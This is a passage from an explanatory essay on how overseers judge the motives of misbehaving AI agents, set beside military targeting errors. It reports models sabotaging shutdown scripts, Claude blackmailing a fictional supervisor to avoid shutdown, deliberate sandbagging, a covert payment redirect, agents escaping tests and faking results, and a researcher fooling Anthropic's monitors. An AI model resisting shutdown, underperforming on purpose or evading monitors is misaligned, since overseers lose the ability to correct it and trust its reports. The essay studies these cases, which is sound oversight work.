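More runs would not have strengthened this result much. Suppose the test had a 50 per cent chance of missing a model that knew it was disobeying, because the model suspected a trap, misunderstood the choice or was unwilling to conceal anything. These reasons would affect every run alike, so even a thousand clean runs could only halve the odds that the model knew. The post recommends changing one's mind very little when a prediction of this sort fails, unless there is good reason to think that the test works. The best reason would be a positive control, in which the same test exposes a model that investigators know is hiding something.

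### Why models resisted being shut down

In July 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI agents, reported that some models sabotaged attempts to switch them off (*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*). They gave each model simple maths problems and, partway through, warned it that its computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled or altered the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs.

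The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shut down couldn't finish the problems it had been asked to solve. Schlatter and colleagues wrote four clearer versions, the strongest of which put allowing shutdown above "literally any other instruction". These reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's models often still resisted. One of them, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs even though the prompt told it to allow shutdown if it had not completed the task.

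The researchers also tested whether the models wanted to survive. Every model they tested resisted more when warned that the computer held its only copy, which would "never run again". The researchers doubted that the models had believed such an unlikely warning, and drew no conclusion about the cause.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. Asking for the next problem triggered the shutdown, so the team counted a run as compliant only if the model did so immediately. In the last version below, the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers.

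| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a notice arrives | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the work is finished | 100% |

In the runs where Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority, and that the environment offered little evidence of a wish to survive.

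The last row of the table is the best evidence for the second conclusion. A model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after finishing the problems as before, but no model resisted after finishing. The rise from 84 to 100 per cent is harder to interpret. The new prompt settled the order of priority, but it also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes taken the instruction to shut down to mean that it should stop calling functions. The team's strict measure had counted those runs as failures, so some of the rise came from clearing up a misunderstanding rather than from reducing resistance.

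Palisade had by then extended its study to 13 models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 initially resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and in 2 per cent when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself.

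One of Palisade's researchers replied that the two groups disagreed less than people supposed. Palisade had never claimed that the models had an overall drive to survive, and both groups thought that the models resisted mostly to finish the task. The researcher also questioned what a successful prompt can show, since there are so many possible prompts that a determined investigator can find one that removes almost any behaviour.

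If each of 20 irrelevant edits has a 10 per cent chance of removing a behaviour by accident, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. The same problem applies to researchers looking for prompts that produce bad behaviour, so readers need to know how many prompts they tried. The Palisade researcher recalled finding shutdown resistance on about the second attempt.

A reader of the original post tested the shared explanation by rewriting the prompt. The reader suspected that the models were behaving as if they were still in training, where an automatic grader rewards finished tasks, so the new prompt let a model earn its points by allowing the shutdown. Resistance fell to zero in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and to one in 100 for codex-mini. With the "never run again" warning added, no model resisted in more than two of 100 runs. The results for o4-mini and codex-mini are less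 convincing because the reader had refined the prompt on those two models, but the reader had not tuned it on o3.

The evidence is therefore fairly strong that these models weren't resisting in order to survive, but weaker that they were merely confused. Ambiguous instructions explain Gemini's behaviour well, but codex-mini and Grok 4 kept resisting after instructions that a person would find hard to misread. Those cases fit better with an eagerness to finish that sometimes outweighs an order. By Ward and colleagues' definition, such a model does intend to stay on, as a means to completing its task.

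People disagree about whether this is worrying. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the models had followed exactly the reasoning that safety researchers fear, in which staying on is useful for almost any goal, and had dropped it only because an explicit order took priority. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a model may reason that shutdown would block its current task without having any general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiments gave evidence only of this task-specific reasoning.

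Thorstad adds that Palisade studied one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models, Grok 4. He is right that this is a narrow basis for predicting how future systems would behave in a catastrophe, though codex-mini's results in the first study show that Grok 4 wasn't unique. In February 2026 Palisade reported similar behaviour in models controlling a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

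### A blackmail threat and a funding email

In 2025 Anthropic researchers and others described experiments in which models blackmailed someone to avoid being switched off, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall in a later report. In the best-known version, Claude learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

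Hopman and colleagues later removed one instruction from such a prompt. The instruction told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate then fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Macar and colleagues found separately that sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models committed blackmail.

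These results show that the 86 per cent doesn't measure how much Claude wanted to survive, but they don't show that the behaviour was innocent. The instruction may have put the idea of a threat into the model's reasoning without making it willing to blackmail. Eighteen per cent is still a high rate for a serious wrong, and an investigator would have to explain those cases too.

Most actions have several causes, which makes them harder to trace by removing one thing at a time. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, two of the researchers on the forensics project, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, the model found a legal review saying that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, it added a warning to the email. When the researchers replaced the review with a dull one, the model never added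 a warning.

Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35 per cent, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when several causes were removed together. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden made almost no difference by itself, but it cut the rate from 19 to 3 per cent once most of the other reasons for concern were removed. An investigator who tested each feature separately would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

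Singh and Kroiz also varied the email's recipient. The model warned the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, a reporter in 29 per cent, a regulator in 23 per cent and landlords in 11 per cent. A model concerned only with human rights should have warned the regulator at least as often as the board, so this one seems to have cared about people with money at stake too. The model's explanations would have been a poor guide to its motives, because it endorsed many at once and did not endorse the ethical one most often.

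### Concluding confusion too soon

These investigations all found something less alarming than the behaviour first suggested. That may be because the models were mostly harmless, or because the method is better at ruling out bad intent than at confirming it. Since none of them confirmed bad intent, the results are consistent with either explanation.

Singh and Kroiz encountered this problem when studying *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Models took an arithmetic test after reading that any model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. DeepSeek R1 often gave wrong answers on purpose, and its reasoning suggested that it had taken this passage as a hint that the user wanted a low score. The sandbagging stopped when Singh and Kroiz edited the material to remove that impression, without ordering the model to do its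 best. The same edits worked on o3, and Singh and Kroiz wrote that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour.

A researcher who had studied o3 in a very similar test objected in the comments. In those experiments, o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequences were unrelated. If o3 had mistaken a description of consequences for an instruction, it should have made the same mistake with the unrelated consequences.

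The authors answered that the prompt had also mentioned deployment, which could have caused the confusion in just those cases. The critic then produced results from prompts without that phrase, running each version 200 times, and many showed the same pattern. The authors accepted that this met their objection and that they had overstated their conclusion about o3. They still disagreed with the critic about how much of o3's sandbagging came from a wish to be deployed, and their conclusion about R1 stands.

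Clarifying a prompt can stop a behaviour whether the model misunderstood or was pursuing a goal. Suppose a clearer prompt would stop a confused model 95 per cent of the time, and would stop a model that is trying to get deployed, but usually defers to its user, 60 per cent of the time. If the behaviour then disappears, the odds that the model was confused rise by a factor of only about 1.6. The critic's experiment was more informative because it kept the text about equally confusing and varied what the model stood to lose. An overseer who suspects an innocent mistake should run both kinds of test before clearing the agent.

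The critic also warned that models often reason their way to the conclusion that the user wanted whatever they were about to do. If overseers readily accept confusion as an excuse, they will usually find one in the model's reasoning. Mythos 5, for example, produced many poor arguments that real people were simulated.

### Investigations with a known answer

Measuring how often investigators are right requires cases where the truth is known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it when asked. Some models defer to users too readily, some oppose the regulation of AI, and some are secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers varied the training methods and how obvious the behaviours were, so that an investigator couldn't succeed just by learning to spot one method.

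The ranking of investigative tools depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. A tool that does well on one set of models may therefore do badly on a model whose bad behaviour arose in another way. The main bottleneck was the AI agent conducting the investigation, so an overseer can't expect better tools to make up for a weak investigator.

AuditBench tests whether an investigator can discover a hidden tendency without an incident to start from. An overseer usually starts with a known action and has to choose between explanations of it. The forensics researchers tried a rough version of that task using a simulated payment to a friend. One model secretly sent the money to an address that differed from the right one by a single letter. Another did the job honestly, and the researchers then altered its record so that the wrong address appeared throughout. A good investigator's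 report should incriminate the first model and clear the second. The researchers call the exercise "hacky" and give no results, but more tests like it would show whether investigators favour guilt or innocence.

### Incidents that won't repeat

An investigator can rerun an incident only if the company kept at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. The agent's model also has to be available, which it wasn't when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Even then, websites or services the agent used may have changed. Another language model can invent plausible responses in their place, but the agent is then no longer in the original situation.

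Chance is a further obstacle, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random and can act differently each time it starts from the same point. One study of an autonomous agent, cited in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), called this randomness a fundamental limit on reconstructing events. An investigator who reran Kimi's coding task ten times would have a 25 per cent chance of never seeing the shortcut. If a model does something once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. Reruns show what the model tends to do in that situation, but if it has two possible reasons for the same act, they may not reveal which one led to the original act.

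### Edits that change too much or too little

It is hard to edit a prompt so that only one thing changes in the model's understanding. Palisade's "never run again" warning raised the stakes of a shutdown and probably also made the situation look like fiction, and either effect could have increased resistance. An edit can also change too little, as when an investigator deletes an instruction from the prompt but overlooks a file that implies the same thing.

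*Propensity Inference* (2026) varied how effective a forbidden action would be and found that this had only a small influence on whether models took it. That is some evidence that the models weren't acting mainly to get the results. But the researchers acknowledge that they didn't know whether the models believed the action was as effective as the experiment intended. If the models never noticed the difference, the experiment didn't test how much they cared about the results.

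An investigator can reduce the problem by asking the model, in separate runs, how it interprets the edited situation, and by making the same change in several ways. If three rewordings that share little except their meaning all have the same effect, the meaning is probably the cause.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It matters less for measuring skill than for measuring alignment, because a model that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can solve it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment evaluation has to establish whether a model actually will misbehave. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its behavior is misleading evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

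Awareness of being tested can make a model misbehave more or less. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of its non-compliant runs. When it had been instructed in advance to comply, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but it raised the possibility in 89 per cent of them. It may have resisted because it treated getting round the shutdown as the point of the exercise. But Schlatter and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that models did more to preserve themselves when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. An investigator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured one.

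Singh and Kroiz distinguish awareness of being evaluated from awareness of being in a simulation. A model that notices something artificial about its surroundings, but can't tell what the investigators are looking for, has no clear way to game the result. In the funding experiment, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. Singh and Kroiz took this as a sign that awareness made little difference. But the comparison depends on the model writing down its suspicions. The two groups would also look alike if the model suspected a test in nearly every run and only sometimes mentioned it.

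The problem seems to be widespread. Anzen Research audited one open-weight model (a model whose trained network anyone can download) and found that it was almost always aware of being evaluated, even when it did nothing wrong. The model's rate of misalignment also differed several-fold between two test configurations. This is a single audit by a little-known group, but it is a reason to distrust any one headline figure.

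Forensic reruns have an advantage here over invented tests because they start from a situation in which the model misbehaved. Each edit removes some of that advantage, since an inserted notice or an invented reply from a website can look out of place. Reruns also come too late to prevent the first incident. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in its cybersecurity incidents. It has since added to those checks a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

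### What military analysts can do instead

A military analyst can't rerun the Uruzgan convoy with one fewer vehicle, or watch a hundred copies of Zemari Ahmadi drive to work. The closest alternative is to do something the people under surveillance will notice and see how they respond, and the analyst gets only one attempt. The arrival of the two jets in Uruzgan was an accidental test of this kind. If the observers had first written down what fighters would do next and what families would do, it would have been harder for them to explain away the convoy's turn to the west.

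Stopping and searching the vehicles, as officers at headquarters had agreed to do, would have been a far better test. A soldier standing beside the truck can tell families from a Taliban unit, even though they look similar as warm shapes on an infrared screen. But a search puts soldiers at risk and isn't possible everywhere a drone can fly.

Checking a second source is often safer than changing the situation. Reporters questioned Ahmadi's employer and Misto's neighbours after the strikes, and questioning them beforehand might have cleared the two men. The second source helps only if it doesn't depend on the first. Asking questions may also warn a real plotter or take longer than the observers think they have.

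Despite these drawbacks, the checks available to the military have an advantage over reruns because they can examine the original case, as when a soldier searches a truck to find out what is in it. A rerun shows what copies of a model do in a reconstruction of the original situation, so the investigator must still argue that the original acted for the same reason.

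## Deciding, reporting and acting on an attribution

Overseers often have to act before they know what an agent intended. Anthropic had to decide what to do about Mythos 5 while its researchers disagreed about what the model believed. The confidence an overseer needs depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an agent is malign, *F* the cost of a false alarm (acting against an innocent agent) and *M* the cost of a miss (leaving a malign agent alone). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

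*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The table sets the cost of a miss at 200. All the costs are illustrative, and only their ratios matter.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person read the transcript | 0.1 | 0.05% |
| Pause the agent | 1 | 0.5% |
| Withdraw the model from use | 50 | 20% |
| Launch a strike that does as much harm, if mistaken, as a missed attack | 200 | 50% |

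If 1 agent in 100 is subversive, the agent that deleted its monitor had about an 8 per cent chance of being subversive, which is enough to justify pausing it but not withdrawing the model. If only 1 agent in 10,000 is subversive, the chance falls to 0.09 per cent, and the overseer should just have somebody read the transcript.

With a threshold of 0.5 per cent, pausing agents can be worthwhile even if most of those paused are innocent. In the earlier example of a million sessions, a monitor flagged 95 malign sessions and 9,999 innocent ones. If pausing one innocent session counts as one unit of harm, pausing every flagged session would cause 9,999 units and prevent 19,000. If the monitor raised twice as many false alarms, pausing every flagged session would cause slightly more harm than it prevented.

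The formula assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If acting prevents only half the damage, as when a pause comes halfway through a theft of data, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent for a pause and to 33 per cent for a withdrawal.

For an emergency stop, *p* should be the probability of serious harm, whatever the motive. An agent wiping a database by mistake needs stopping as urgently as one doing it on purpose. The motive matters more afterwards, when developers choose between a simple filter and something much more expensive.

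A pause also gives the overseer time to gather evidence. If the company has saved the transcript and files, investigators can rerun the agent and let it resume if they clear it. Some pauses do lasting damage, for instance by leaving a database half converted, but most do little harm. A strike kills people and destroys much of the evidence that might have shown they were innocent.

The 50 per cent threshold for a strike is also too low whenever a milder response is available, because the formula compares acting only with doing nothing. Suppose stopping and searching the vehicles in Uruzgan would have meant a loss of 1 and prevented 90 per cent of the harm from a real attack. With the table's figures, a strike would have been better than a search only if the observers were more than about 90 per cent sure that the convoy was hostile.

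### What to keep separate in a report

An overseer should report separately on what the agent did, what it knew, why it acted and how general the tendency is. The evidence can be strong for one of these and poor for another, as it is for Mythos 5.

| | Finding for Mythos 5 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | Published a malicious package on a real public registry | Very strong, from the logs |
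| What it knew | Had written that this would be wrong on the real internet, and had seen many signs that the registry was real; its actual belief is unresolved | Weak on belief |
| Why it acted | Probably to finish the exercise, with too little regard for possible harm | Moderate, from reruns |
| How general it is | Also exceeded its limits in nine of 43 runs of a separate British test | Fairly strong for cybersecurity exercises, weak for other work |

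Anthropic treated some of these questions as one in a letter to Congress about its incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter, which described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this position. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they kept attacking after they had seen signs that the systems were real.

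First accounts of a motive can be wrong. Early coverage of the Hugging Face attack, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the agents' goal as stealing the answers to their test. METR's investigators later concluded that most of the agents were mainly after information about the scorer. Those first reports could have described the break-in just as fully without giving a motive.

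Reports should also preserve disagreement. The drone pilot in Uruzgan softened one of the analysts' objections and never passed on another. An overseer who summarises several reviewers' opinions can lose a dissenting view in the same way, so the decision-maker should see the dissenter's own words.

### Three levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers say which of three kinds of evidence they have for a claim about misalignment.

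- *Behavioural evidence* establishes what a model does. A typical claim is that a certain behaviour occurs at a certain rate, in a stated setting and by a stated method of scoring.
- *Functional evidence* establishes what the behaviour causes. It has to produce a harmful effect consistently, in a setting like real use and across reasonable changes of wording and user. If the claim is that a model misleads people, researchers will usually need to test it on people.
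- *Causal-mechanistic evidence* establishes why the behaviour happens. Researchers have to intervene on the supposed cause and test other explanations, because a correlation isn't enough.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that behavioural evidence can be enough to start monitoring, investigate further or note a fault in a model's published documentation. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use or for outside regulation. Causal-mechanistic evidence suits a formal argument that a system will stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. These pairings are only a rough guide. They add that the right standard also depends on how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives, as in the formula above.

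In their view, many published claims go beyond their evidence because researchers start with a striking behaviour and describe it in words that imply a motive. "Deception" and "self-preservation" suggest why the model acted, when the researchers may have measured only what it did. Many studies also lack the control experiments that would rule out other explanations, such as role-play or an ambiguous instruction.

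A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest cases that looked deceptive, such as sarcasm, deliberate wrong answers in a game and translations of somebody else's lie. The probes often raised false alarms, so they seem to have detected the topic or style of deception more than any intent to deceive. The researchers also checked a deception benchmark whose designers had reported that people agreed with 97.1 per cent of its labels, and found that in 18 per cent of its scenarios the prompt lacked the facts needed to judge whether the model had deceived anyone.

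The instruction that Hopman and colleagues removed from the blackmail prompt was clearly one cause of the blackmail, but this causal evidence doesn't establish the model's motive. Gupta and colleagues' third level covers both prompt conditions and internal mechanisms, so a researcher could reach that level for a narrow claim about a prompt and then write as if they had established the motive too.

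The main objection to their proposal is that demanding better evidence can become a reason to do nothing. The makers of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels called for more research to delay regulation long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues reply that people may need to act on uncertain evidence, but shouldn't describe it as settled. The threshold formula supports this, since an overseer can be right to pause an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of being malign without being justified in reporting that it is.

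### The Pentagon's 2022 action plan

The Pentagon's broadest response to its mistaken strikes was the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved in August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike. One of its 11 objectives was to reduce misidentification, which the plan attributed partly to confirmation bias. It called for red teams to challenge the prevailing reading of a target, and for other specialists to help commanders understand who lived near a target and how they used the area. The plan also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past incidents and spread the lessons, and called for a standard way to record and investigate reports of harm.

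In July 2023 the department revised its *Law of War Manual* to say that commanders must presume people to be civilians unless the information available indicates otherwise. The manual sets no numerical threshold, so two officers can apply the same presumption and disagree about when the evidence overcomes it. But the presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to attack. The controller in Uruzgan had started from the opposite assumption when he called the vehicles bad within moments of hearing about them.

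There seems to be no published test of whether the plan reduced misidentification, and the Pentagon's annual totals of civilian deaths can't show whether it did. Reported deaths rose sharply in 2025, after officials had begun to dismantle the programme, but all of them came from a bombing campaign in Yemen that would have put more civilians at risk under any rules. The strike on Misto came less than nine months after Austin approved the plan. An official blamed the strike partly on insufficient red teaming, which is a failure to use the safeguard, so the case is weak evidence of how well a properly staffed red team would have done.

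Experiments on group decisions suggest that red teams may help. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people decided better after a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than after hearing only the expert. But in 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one who had been told to disagree. Listeners may discount an objection if they know it is someone's job to object.

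In the Uruzgan case, an analyst and a military lawyer were sincere dissenters. They were right, but they could not speak directly to the man who ordered the strike. A separate red team would have had the same problem unless its objections reached him or could delay the strike. Overseers of AI agents can arrange a challenge more easily, by having a second reviewer argue for an explanation that the first rejected. But if both reviewers are copies of one model, they may miss the same things. METR's second AI analyst, for example, was even more lenient than the first.

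In early 2025 the Pentagon, by then under Pete Hegseth, moved to close the centre and the policy office responsible for the plan, although Congress had written the centre into law. Central Command's civilian harm team has since shrunk to one person, officials say. Some casualty reporting continues. According to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn, 2026), the department's latest report to Congress newly acknowledged nine deaths and 14 injuries on top of the toll for 2025, but the military has left dozens of victims from that year unaccounted for. Annual casualty reports can't replace a red team, which is most useful before a strike.

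### METR's proposal for investigating AI incidents

Military units in Iraq and Syria often investigated their own strikes. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, since a finding of misalignment may delay a product. On 28 July 2026 METR proposed that the companies keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst incidents.

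As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would first ask which models took part in the misbehaviour, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, asking whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had rewarded such behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with that.

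To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This would be the most direct test of whether the training data caused the behaviour, but it could mean repeating expensive training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. Its own work on the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this standard, partly because OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

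METR's May Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, faked results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents are serious, but counting them can't establish that a model has a hidden goal that it carries from job to job. An agent that fakes a result to make its work look finished may have no aim beyond that task. If a model had a persistent goal, its agents on unrelated jobs would work towards the same end, such as weakening their monitors, even when this did nothing for the job.

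The companies' monitors would have to catch an agent that did have such a goal. For the same report, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. In a progress report, METR (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. That depends on models continuing to write down their plans. According to METR's *Updates*, staff from METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October.

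### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The estimate rests partly on a claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term roughly means a dangerous tendency that appears across many situations and that the company has not noticed, such as a persistent hidden goal.

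Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models and its assessment of their alignment. From each, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If models can recognise tests, for example, both the current assessment and the good record of earlier models are weaker evidence. The report lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March, when it disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

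METR published its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

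Someone can agree that the risk is low and still doubt that the company would notice if it weren't. If 95 per cent of safe models and 50 per cent of dangerous ones would pass an assessment, a pass only about halves the odds that a model is dangerous, and most of the reassurance has to come from elsewhere. A model's limited capability can provide that reassurance for now, but this argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

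Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

### Who can check the investigators

Also in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Giving an evaluator more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information that could help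 rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so an outside reader can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. They say no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Such powers would have helped METR during its first visit to OpenAI, when it had only the transcripts the company had chosen.

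An investigator with full powers would still need a reliable way to tell whether a model is dangerous. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that none yet exists. She points out that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before the companies have made claims precise enough to check.
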